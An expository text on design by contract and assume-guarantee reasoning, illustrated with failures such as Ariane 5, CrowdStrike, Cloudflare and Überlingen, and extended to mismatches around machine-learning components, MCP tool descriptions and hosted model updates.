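- A precondition must be true before one piece of a program calls another. The caller is responsible for it.
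- A postcondition must be true when the called routine finishes, provided the precondition was true. The routine is responsible for it.
- An invariant is a consistency rule that stays true of a component's data from one call to the next. For example, a store of river readings might always keep them in order of time.

A set of notes also titled *Design by Contract* gives the example of a routine that calculates the square root of x. The precondition is that x is at least zero, and the postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals x. Even in this simple example, the postcondition is slightly wrong. A routine that returned −3 as the square root of 9 would meet it, and a correct routine would sometimes break it because computers round most square roots.

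A precondition applies only when a call begins. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) explains that this suits programs that do one thing after another. The parts of a rocket run at the same time and keep exchanging values, so their contracts have to cover behaviour over time.

### Assumptions and guarantees

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) presents a more general theory, developed for a European project on computers built into machines such as cars and aircraft. The theory starts from the idea of a run, a complete history of every value in the system. One run of the flood-warning system might be all the readings and alarms of a particular year.

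A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of runs in which the assumption holds, and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. A component, M, is the set of runs it can produce. It satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, whenever the component produces a run in which the assumption holds, the guarantee holds too.

Suppose the warning program assumes that the river is between 0 and 15 metres deep, and guarantees an alarm within 60 seconds when the level passes 5 metres. A program that does this up to 15 metres and crashes at 16 satisfies the contract. If the assumption could never hold, every program would satisfy the contract, because no run could violate it. A supplier can therefore make a contract easier to meet by assuming more, so a buyer needs to read the assumptions as carefully as the guarantees.

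Two contracts can be written differently and still accept exactly the same components. To remove this ambiguity, Benveniste and colleagues replace the guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A, the set of runs in which the guarantee holds or the assumption A fails. The formulas below apply only to contracts in this form.

A contract (A, G) can safely replace another contract (A′, G′) if

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

The new part has to accept every situation the old one accepted, and promise at least as much. For the warning program, that works out as follows:

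| Program | River level it assumes | Alarm within | Can it replace the current program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 to 15 m | 60 seconds | |
| Wider range | 0 to 20 m | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Faster alarm | 0 to 10 m | 10 seconds | No, because the river may reach 12 m |

The reused Ariane unit had the same weakness as the program with the faster alarm, because it assumed a narrower range of values than the new rocket would produce.

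When engineers join two parts, the contract for the pair is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined contract includes both parts' guarantees. It may assume less about the environment than the two separate contracts do, because one part may supply what the other needs. The last term in the formula covers runs in which a part breaks its own guarantee. Those runs cannot happen if both parts satisfy their contracts, so the environment does not have to prevent them.

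For example, suppose the gauge assumes a battery voltage of at least 11 volts and guarantees readings between 0 and 15 metres, which is the range the warning program assumes. The pair's only remaining assumption is then the battery voltage. If a new gauge reports true levels up to 20 metres, the pair also assumes that the river stays at or below 15 metres. The mismatch remains, but a hydrologist can now judge it because it is stated as an assumption about the river.

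Benveniste and colleagues proved that if each part satisfies its own contract, the joined parts satisfy the combined contract. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the formula for any number of parts, which matters because parts can be compatible in pairs and still conflict as a group. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that does the calculation. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) covers the easily overlooked step of removing the variables that only connect the parts, so that the combined contract describes what is visible from outside.

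### The Ariane conversion as a contract

The Ariane inertial unit failed when its software converted the horizontal bias, BH, to a 16-bit whole number. A contract for that conversion could have been quite short:

- Assumption: BH is between −32,768 and 32,767.
- Guarantee: the result is BH, rounded to a whole number.

A routine that produces an error at 40,000 satisfies this contract. People who know the trajectory have to determine whether the rocket will keep BH within the assumed range. They would supply a bound on BH, and the check would be whether every value within that bound is also within the range.

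The BH values in this table are invented. The new bound is five times the old one because Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

| Trajectory used | Possible values of BH | Always between −32,768 and 32,767? |
|---|---|---|
| Old rocket | 0 to 10,000 | Yes, so the check passes |
| New rocket | 0 to 50,000 | No, for example 40,000 |
| None supplied | Anything | No |

The contract check cannot pass unless somebody supplies a trajectory, which is an advantage over testing. The supplier of the Ariane unit could not run a test with a trajectory it did not have, and nothing flagged the missing test. With a contract, somebody would have had to find a bound.

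The unit's specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. An engineer who needed a number could easily have mistakenly used the Ariane 4 figure, and the check would then have passed.

### When each part relies on the other

Suppose two programs, P and Q, keep sending each other a number. P guarantees that its number is at most 100 as long as Q's is, and Q makes the same guarantee in return. These guarantees don't ensure that either number stays at or below 100. If each program copies what it receives, both could send 500 forever without breaking either guarantee.

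The composition formula avoids this mistake. A run with both numbers at 500 breaks no guarantee, but it meets neither assumption, so the pair's combined assumption excludes it. The combined contract therefore does not cover that run, and something outside the pair would have to prevent it.

The circular argument becomes sound if it has a starting point and a delay. Suppose both programs start with a number no higher than 100, and each new number depends only on what the other program sent a second earlier. If both numbers are no higher than 100 at one second, the two guarantees ensure the same at the next, so the copying programs would never exceed 100.

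This argument works for promises that something bad will never happen, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. If P will send a file once Q confirms that it is ready, and Q will confirm once it has the file, both programs can keep their promises and wait forever.

### Would a precondition have saved Ariane 5?

Jézéquel and Meyer wrote that the limit on the horizontal bias (BH) was in an obscure part of a mission document and nowhere in the code. They proposed stating it in Eiffel as a precondition that the horizontal bias must not exceed a maximum. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash, though they acknowledged the risk of judging after the event.

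One reason they gave was that Eiffel can check preconditions automatically during tests, which might have revealed the error. The more important one was that a competent review team would have compared every call with its precondition and seen at once that the old code did not suit the new rocket. They accepted that the project would probably have switched the checks off in flight to save computing time.

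Ken Garlington, an engineer familiar with safety-critical software, disagreed. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, argued that a review would have worked only if several things had all gone right:

1. Somebody wrote the precondition, and wrote it correctly, although the team considered an overflow improbable.
2. The reviewers understood the whole rocket, which was another company's responsibility.
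3. They read the code. In Garlington's experience, senior system engineers often prefer documents in plain English.
4. They gave this precondition enough attention among a great many others, and worked out the possible range of BH.
5. They had the Ariane 5 trajectory.

If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Nobody knows the real chances, but "probably" is hard to justify when every step has to succeed.

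Garlington also found faults in the proposed precondition. It set an upper limit but no lower one, so a large negative number would have passed. He also objected that it took a whole number as its input and so came too late to catch the error. This criticism applies to the version he quoted but not to the one printed in the magazine *Computer*, which takes a floating-point number.

Automatic checks during testing would not have helped much either. Garlington pointed out in a draft of the critique that the supplier had no Ariane 5 data, and that Ariane 4 data would never have violated the precondition. A realistic test of the whole system would have exposed the error without any precondition in the code. If the engineers had left the check on in flight, a violation would have triggered an exception, and the unit's specification required it to shut down after any exception. The rocket would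 still have been lost unless they had also changed that rule.

Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, argued in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that software engineers were the wrong people to blame. The size of BH depended on the rocket's velocity, which is a matter of physics, so he thought choosing how much memory to give it was a job for system engineers. He wrote that the flight would have failed in the same way if a chip had done the conversion with the same amount of memory, and that calling this a hardware design error would have been as meaningless as calling the actual failure a software error.

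Le Lann wanted system engineers to state the whole problem precisely and prove that their design solves it before anyone builds the parts. To reuse an old design, they would check that the problem it solved was at least as demanding as the new one. This check closely resembles the rule for replacing one contract with another. Le Lann and Meyer therefore disagreed more about who should state the assumption, and where, than about whether to state it. Both had an interest in the answer, since Meyer worked for the company behind Eiffel and Le Lann's group had developed a method of the kind he recommended.

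Both accounts are consistent with calling the loss a requirements error, since nobody carried the limit over into the requirements for Ariane 5. That diagnosis suggests correcting the way requirements are written and testing the whole system, but a range statement in the code can still be useful. If a language forced programmers to write "no protection here" beside an unprotected conversion, safety reviewers would at least have a chance to see the decision, even if some of them skimmed over it.

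In an online exchange, Meyer and Gillon (2000) disagreed about what the Ariane project had reused. Meyer said that programmers who design by contract normally reuse a module through its contract, including its conditions of use. Gillon replied that the project had reused a complete piece of equipment rather than a software module. If so, few of the rocket's engineers had reason to look inside the code, where a precondition would be.

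The argument for stating the limit still holds despite these criticisms. None of the critics defended leaving it in an obscure document, and the inquiry board wanted suppliers to declare such limits. But the claim that an Eiffel precondition would probably have saved the rocket does not hold, because so much else would have had to change. Somebody who knew the new trajectory had to learn about the limit, and the programming language made little difference to that.

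### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in a simple count.

CrowdStrike's security program, called a sensor, runs partly in the operating system's kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the sensor files of patterns to compare with activity on the machine. For one type of pattern, added in February 2024, a definitions file listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

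The mismatch went unnoticed for months because the early patterns had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. All 12 automated test cases had that wildcard, and the stress test also used a pattern that matched any value. Four updates between March and April caused no trouble.

One of the new patterns on 19 July required a specific value for the 21st input. A checking program, the Content Validator, compared the update with the definitions file and approved it because the file specified 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed the computer.

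CrowdStrike had a written contract and software that enforced it on the patterns, but nobody had compared the contract with the code on the other side of the interface. A precondition on the lookup, that the position must be no greater than the number of values supplied, would have been false for position 21.

CrowdStrike added a check of this kind on 25 July. On the day of the crash, it had also written a tool that compares the two counts when programmers build the sensor. Unlike additional test cases, that tool would have caught the error in February whatever patterns the testers chose.

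The CrowdStrike case supports Jézéquel and Meyer's argument better than Ariane does. The assumption concerned a simple count, and one company had both the definition and the code, so Garlington's concerns about missing data and expertise hardly apply. His doubt about whether anyone would write the check still applies, because CrowdStrike wrote it only after the crash.

Even after the failure, CrowdStrike described the interface in two ways. Its *Executive Summary* (2024) says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, whereas the full report says that the sensor supplied 20 values to patterns that expected 21. Both describe the same mismatch, but a contract has to specify which side is the supplier.

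### Cloudflare: a limit that the code did check

Cloudflare handles web traffic for a large number of sites. On 18 November 2025, many of them began showing error pages, and traffic took about three hours to mostly recover. Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the outage the same day.

One of Cloudflare's services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model reads a list of traits, or features, from a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes. To save time, the software reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. About 60 were in use, so the limit seemed high enough.

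The features came from a database query that asked for the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying which database. This had worked because the account running the query could see only one database's columns. That morning, engineers changed the permissions for a good reason unrelated to bots, and the query began to return the columns of a second database as well. The file grew past 200 features. (Cloudflare says in one place that it doubled in size, which would not take 60 features past 200, and in another that the rows more than doubled.)

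Unlike the Ariane software, this program checked its limit. But it had no code to handle a failed check, so it stopped and visitors got errors. When a program doesn't handle a false precondition, a bad input can cause an outage.

Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but that version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. This was less disruptive overall, but the wrong scores looked like ordinary data, as the false angle reading did on the 737 MAX.

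In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare said it was reviewing the "interface contracts" between its critical services on the assumption that each interface would fail at some point. It named two places where this approach could have protected customers. The bot service could have used tested default values when it received a bad file, and the main traffic software could have let visitors through when the bot service failed. In *Code Orange* (2026), posted in May, Cloudflare reported that this programme was complete.

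A contract for the file could have stated the limit of 200, and a check before distribution would have stopped the oversized version. The cause would have been much harder to anticipate, because the engineers who changed the permissions would have needed to know that another team's query relied on the old permissions. The developers of Hadoop had the same difficulty with their file store.

Both companies were explaining their own failures to customers, and neither account is an independent inquiry. But the accounts include admissions that a company would have little reason to invent, such as the missing checks.

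### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The mathematics of contracts is reliable. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) sets out the definitions in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. But a proof about a particular system holds only under the assumptions that people have included. Cloudflare could have correctly proved that its bot service would handle any file with up to 200 features, but the proof would not have applied to the file that arrived on 18 November, which had more than 200.

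A written assumption can also be false. A formal check of MCAS would have calculated the consequences of Boeing's optimistic four-second figure for pilots' reactions without testing the figure itself.

Benveniste and colleagues (2018) see much of the practical value of contracts in the work done before any proof. They write that suppliers often receive an incomplete description of the conditions in which their part will operate, with no mention of some failure modes or of interference from shared equipment. Having to fill in a contract's assumptions prompts people to ask about these conditions early. Companies in the European project reportedly found that contracts substantially improved their requirements, although this is the participants' own judgment, reported by some of the people who developed the method.

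## Case studies and theory: systems of independently managed systems

A contract between two components works only if whoever controls each component accepts it. CrowdStrike owned both sides of its faulty interface and could correct either, but neither an airline nor a foreign air traffic control centre can dictate the other's procedures. Engineers call such an arrangement a system of systems, because different organisations own, run and change its members.

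### Maier's two tests

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposes two tests for a system of systems. Its members must still be useful when separated, and their owners must run them at least partly for their own purposes while they are connected. Size and distance don't matter. A missile is a single system, however complex, because its motor is no use without the rest. Radars and missile batteries that different services buy and command are a system of systems, even if they are all on one ship.

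Maier distinguished three types by how much central authority there is. Later writers added a fourth, "acknowledged", which appears in IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*.

| Type | Central authority | Maier's example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose, though members can still work alone | Most air defence networks |
| Acknowledged | Members recognise common objectives, but the centre has limited authority | (added later) |
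| Collaborative | A central body agrees standards with the members but cannot enforce them | The Internet |
| Virtual | There is no central authority and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web |

According to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the owner of a directed system may have the authority and the money to require changes to its members, while in acknowledged and collaborative systems each member's owner decides whether to change it. CMS could appoint the integrator that HealthCare.gov lacked, but a virtual system has nobody who could appoint one.

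A designer who can't control what happens inside the member systems can work only on the interfaces between them. Maier wrote that "there is nothing else to architect". The Internet's standards bodies, for example, specify how computers format and address packets of data, and leave the computers and cables to other people.

Even at the interfaces, Maier advised designers to control very little, because members can refuse to take part. The group that standardised digital video specified how to decompress a file but not how to compress one. Any player could then show any video, and companies could still compete on compression, so they had less reason to reject the standard.

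Maier thought projects got into trouble when they overestimated their control. On the International Space Station, national agencies built their parts largely independently, but most of the parts could do little alone. One Russian component had to keep all the others in orbit, and NASA had limited influence over whether or when it would arrive. Maier argued that a project without that control should pay for duplicate functions so that it can manage without any one member.

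### Behaviour that no specification describes

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that no member's specification describes. Suppose 1,000 local flood-warning offices each request the latest readings from a national server every 10 seconds. The server can answer 200 requests a second. Normally the requests are spread out, so about 100 arrive each second.

One day the server restarts, and all the offices' programs reconnect in the same second and send their requests together from then on. Every 10 seconds the server answers 200 requests, rejects 800, and is then idle for nine seconds. The programs' request rate and the server's capacity both still meet their specifications.

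Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) includes unwanted synchronisation of this kind in a catalogue of problems. Others are thrashing, in which a computer spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, and deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever. Habits that spread among AI agents would also belong in the catalogue if no agent's specification mentions copying. The catalogue shows what kinds of trouble occur but not how often. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* points out that most of Mogul's examples concern operating systems and networks that became slow or unfair, and few were outright failures.

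Rushby also says that such failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent. The failure in the flood-warning example certainly is, because anyone with both specifications could find the problem with simple arithmetic. They could fix it by making each program wait a random time before reconnecting.

Other behaviour is hard to derive even when someone looks for it. Twelve systems with 20 possible states each have about 4 million billion combinations, and checking a million of them per second would take 130 years. Contracts can shrink the problem by letting engineers reason about what each part promises instead of all its internal states. But in a system of systems, some owners keep their designs secret, and others change them before anyone has finished the analysis. So whether people could have derived a failure depends on the information they could get as well as the mathematics.

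### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, found no technical defects in either aircraft.

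Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and predicts their paths. If two aircraft are about to collide, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The controller learns of these instructions only if a crew reports them by radio.

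The last minute went like this (times are UTC):

- 21:34:42. TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic.
- 21:34:49. The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. The message takes almost eight seconds.
- 21:34:56. TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's crew have just begun to descend.
- 21:34:59. The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb. The captain replies, "He is guiding us down."
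- 21:35:03. The controller repeats the instruction to descend. He then places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, when it is on the left.
- 21:35:19. The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent. The controller doesn't hear them, because another aircraft is calling him on a different frequency.
- 21:35:32. The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet.

The controller had acted at least a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. Still, the BFU concluded that his instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions were also workable.

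| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, as the controller says | Stays level, with no TCAS instruction | They miss |
| Climbs, as TCAS says | Descends, as TCAS says | They should miss |
| Descends, as the controller says | Descends, as TCAS says | They collide |

Each instruction relied on an assumption about the other aircraft. The controller assumed that the Boeing would stay level, and the designers of TCAS assumed that both crews would obey it. TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. It never did so here because the two aircraft stayed at almost the same height as they descended.

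### Which instruction came first?

The Tupolev's operations manual described keeping a visual lookout and obeying air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. It also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction. A crew told to climb by TCAS and to descend by the controller could not comply with both parts of the manual.

The international rules were little better. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, warned in a technical annex against doing the opposite of what TCAS advised, but its operating procedures left the choice to the pilot. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

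The JAA, a group of European aviation authorities, had foreseen this conflict and advised pilots in a 1998 leaflet to follow TCAS if its instructions contradicted a controller's. The leaflet had no legal force for these flights because neither airline's country belonged to the group. The collision was foreseeable, though it was emergent in the sense that neither system's specification described it.

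The accident also had more ordinary causes. The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance on the radar system had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to telephone Zurich 11 times but couldn't get through. If the Zurich controller had acted in time, TCAS would not have issued an instruction.

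Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. ICAO has since adopted that order of priority, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, an article on a website for pilots. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its instructions when one crew does the opposite of what it advises.

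The BFU also recommended having at least two controllers on duty in Zurich at all times and an automatic link to show TCAS instructions to controllers. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

The new priority works even when the controller does not know about the TCAS instruction, so it is a good rule for systems under separate management. However, it depends on every crew learning it.

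### One flight plan and two points called DVL

A failure on 28 August 2023 began with a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, received the plan from the European agency Eurocontrol, which had accepted it. The plan followed the international format, but the route included two navigation points with the code DVL, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy.

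NATS's software confused the two points and could not work out the part of the route that crossed the UK. It stopped, as designed, to keep unreliable data from reaching controllers. The backup received the same plan and stopped too, much as the second inertial unit had on Ariane 5. Staff had to process flight plans by hand, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The airline and Eurocontrol had followed their rules, and NATS had followed its own when it stopped the system. The route search is harder to defend because it rejected a valid flight plan. NATS could correct its own software, but it could not alone change the practice of letting distant points share a code.

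### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow would expect accidents like Überlingen. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that the theory depends on two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, so operators have little time to respond. Perrow held that a system with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent.

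Perrow argues that adding safety devices does not solve this, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. TCAS was also an added safety device, and without it the controller's late instruction would have worked. The new rule settles that conflict, but Perrow could reply that the next accident will come from a different conflict. This is especially plausible where independent owners keep changing their systems.

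Leveson answers that engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is. In her view, accidents happen because nobody imposed or enforced the necessary constraints on how the parts behave. Engineers do not have to predict every way of breaking a constraint, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every possible cause of sinking. Engineers can also remove a hazard or separate the parts, which may simplify the system.

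Air traffic control is one of Leveson's main examples. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) attributes its safety to deliberately loose coupling. Designers divide the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, and the distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct mistakes. At Überlingen, the aircraft had lost that distance before either instruction could take effect. The missing constraint was also easy to state, since the JAA had already published it.

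Leveson and colleagues object that accident rates do not match Perrow's classification of industries. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining ranks low on his scale but has historically been very dangerous. However, overall accident rates are not a fair test, because Perrow's prediction concerns accidents that arise from interactions, and a mine can be dangerous for other reasons, such as collapsing roofs.

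Perrow acknowledged a more serious problem in a footnote. He might have judged how complex and coupled some systems were partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, his classification cannot explain the accidents. Leveson's account has a similar weakness, because after almost any accident an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented it.

A better test would measure coupling and complexity from the designs of systems with similar hazards before accidents occur, then count interaction accidents per hour of operation. Separate teams would list the constraints each system needs and check whether its owners enforce them.

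Perrow's theory would gain support if accidents kept coming from interactions nobody had listed, and if they became more frequent as coupling and complexity increased, however well the owners enforced the listed constraints. Leveson's would gain support if most accidents involved a violation of a listed constraint, and if complex systems had few accidents when their owners enforced the constraints. For systems of systems, researchers would also need to record whether anyone had the authority to impose each constraint. Otherwise they could mistake an accident like Überlingen, where a known rule did not bind everyone, for one caused by an interaction that nobody could have foreseen.

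## Surveys and field studies: learned components used outside their tested conditions

A company that builds its product on another company's AI model is in much the same position as a member of a system of systems, because the provider runs the model and can change it. The model is also a learned component, such as an image classifier or a language model, which gets its behaviour from the examples its developers train it on. No programmer wrote down what it will do with a given input, so nobody can look up its limits in the code, as an engineer could have done with the conversion that failed on Ariane 5.

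### Ordinary inputs in a different mix

The limit on Ariane 5 was a number, whereas the operating envelope of a learned component (the range of conditions it was designed and tested for) is a distribution, made up of the kinds of input in the training and test data and how common each kind was. Suppose a council has a program that recognises blocked drains in photographs, and its developers trained and tested it on photos taken by day in dry weather. A photo taken at night in heavy rain has the same format and size, and every pixel has a permitted value, so the program will still answer "blocked" or "clear". The Ariane overflow produced an error, but here the caller gets a well-formed answer that may be little better than a guess.

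The program's flags can also become less reliable when the photos are of a familiar kind but fewer of them show blocked drains. Suppose the program catches 90 per cent of blocked drains and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clear ones. It first checks photos that residents send in with complaints, 10 per cent of which show a blocked drain. The council then switches to photos from a routine survey of every street, of which only 1 per cent do. If the program's error rates stay the same, the share of its flags that are correct falls from about 67 per cent to about 15 per cent.

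| | Complaints | Street survey |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocked drains | 1,000 | 100 |
| Blocked drains flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Clear drains flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

A second program sends a repair crew to every flagged drain. The council approved it because it expected two trips in three to find a blockage. With the survey photos, 85 per cent of the trips are wasted, although neither program has changed and the 90 and 5 per cent figures are still correct. The assumption that failed was about the share of blocked drains in the whole batch. A precondition on each call would not help, because nothing is wrong with any single photo.

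### What data scientists and engineers didn't tell each other

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, looked for mistaken assumptions of this sort in real projects. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), they interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020. In machine-learning projects, data scientists build the model, software engineers fit it into a larger system, and operations staff run it. The researchers found 140 mismatches in the interviews and traced them to 232 pieces of information that somebody had not passed on.

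The largest share, 36 per cent, concerned the trained model, which engineers often received without test cases or a specification. Another 16 per cent concerned the computers the model would run on, and 15 per cent concerned the model's purpose. One data scientist described the typical assignment as "Go do some data science to it".

Missing statistics about the training data or the live data made up only about 4 per cent. Someone would need these statistics to notice a change like the one in the drain example. Such changes may have been rare, but they are also harder to notice than a missing specification, which an engineer knows about on the first day, because a different mix of inputs causes no error message.

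The study cannot show how many failures better communication would prevent, because the researchers interviewed only their own contacts and excluded any problem that sharing information would not have solved. A follow-up survey drew 31 replies, 15 of them from people already interviewed. Respondents rated nearly every item as important, but their priorities differed by job. Data scientists put evaluation results first, while software engineers wanted test cases, known limitations and help interpreting the model's output. A document that one group considers complete may therefore omit what the other needs.

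Also in 2021, Wan and colleagues examined ready-made models that programmers rent from cloud companies, in *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025) catalogues mistakes in using such services. In one example, a program sent documents one at a time to Microsoft's language-detection service, although the service accepts batches. The answers should be the same, but the program runs more slowly and creates more network traffic. A count of misuses therefore mixes faults that give wrong answers with faults that only waste time or money. *MLmisFinder* (2026) presents a way to detect misuses automatically.

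### Tool descriptions that don't match the code

Language models now choose and call other programs, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by Anthropic. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a list of accepted arguments, and a description in ordinary language. The model picks a tool based on this information without seeing the tool's code, and MCP has no built-in check that the description is true.

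Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93 per cent did not match. Most mismatches concerned what the tool does, and descriptions often overstated it. Others concerned side effects, as in the researchers' example of a tool described as a weather query that also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

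The 9.93 per cent figure also comes from a learned component. Shi and colleagues had a language model judge whether each pair was consistent, asked it again with the question reversed, and used a third step to settle disagreements. They report that this made the checker more accurate. But if it flagged 9.93 per cent of the tools with the same error rates as the drain program, only 5.8 per cent of the tools were really inconsistent.

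Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied 10,831 servers and found that 3,449 (32 per cent) had a description that gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and 3,093 had descriptions that omitted what a tool returns. These shares are not directly comparable with the other study's much lower ones, because Wang and colleagues counted servers, and one server usually has several tools.

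They also tested whether the wording of a description affects which server a model chooses. Among several servers that did the same job, the model chose the one whose description met their standard 72 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. This preference gives developers a good reason to write clear descriptions, but it may also reward those who exaggerate, since the model cannot check the description against the code.

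### A new model under the old name

Software that calls a hosted model identifies it by name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine model providers and seven hosting companies to check how well outsiders can tell what is behind that name. A provider can change the model without changing the name. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released ten versions under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months.

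All nine providers offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document how a customer can stay on a fixed one. Two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. One person did the scoring, though a colleague audited the evidence. The study covers only what companies disclose, so it shows that a customer could miss a change, but not how often changes cause harm.

The same model can also behave differently on different companies' computers. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested six models with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces). It ran each model on its own machines and compared the results with those from 103 hosted versions. Of the hosted versions, 24 were less accurate by more than chance would explain.

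Some of the causes were familiar interface faults. Two hosts of the model Muse Spark Open returned booking references as numbers when the tool expected text, so a reference such as 00417 would lose its zeros. These hosts scored about 50 per cent on a test of tool use, against 59 per cent on the firm's own machines, but did about as well as the firm's machines on the other two tests. One host of another model, GLM-5.3, cut off responses after 16,384 tokens, or pieces of text. Its score on hard science questions fell from 63.6 to 7.6 per cent because the model often reached the limit before giving an answer.

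These faults are avoidable, since all 22 hosted versions of one DeepSeek model matched the reference. An ordinary integration test would probably have exposed the known faults, but only if it used the real service instead of a stand-in.

An announced update can also cause trouble, because a model may improve on average but get worse at one job. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the firm's overall index but 3 points lower on its index for coding agents. Most of the drop came from a question-answering test on which the new model left out key facts more often.

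### How often each model guesses

A programmer can often replace one company's language model with another's by changing a few lines, since both take text and return text. The two models may still behave very differently on questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's not-correct responses that were wrong answers, rather than partial answers or no answer. The figures below come from the firm's November article on GPT-6.2 and from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

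| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

"High" was the top setting for Argon, so the table does not compare a model at full effort with one at reduced effort. But each company defines its own settings, and the same label may use different amounts of computation. Carbon's rate also varied with the setting, from 4 per cent at medium effort to 11 per cent at high, so a caller who raises the effort to get better answers may also get more guesses.

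A model's guessing rate also depends on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15 per cent for that model on an earlier set of questions. The firm then revised the set, removing public questions and ones that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting errors. Argon's rate fell to 4 per cent, while that of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, barely changed, from 51 to 50. A rate measured on one set of questions is therefore likely to differ from the rate in a service that receives different ones.

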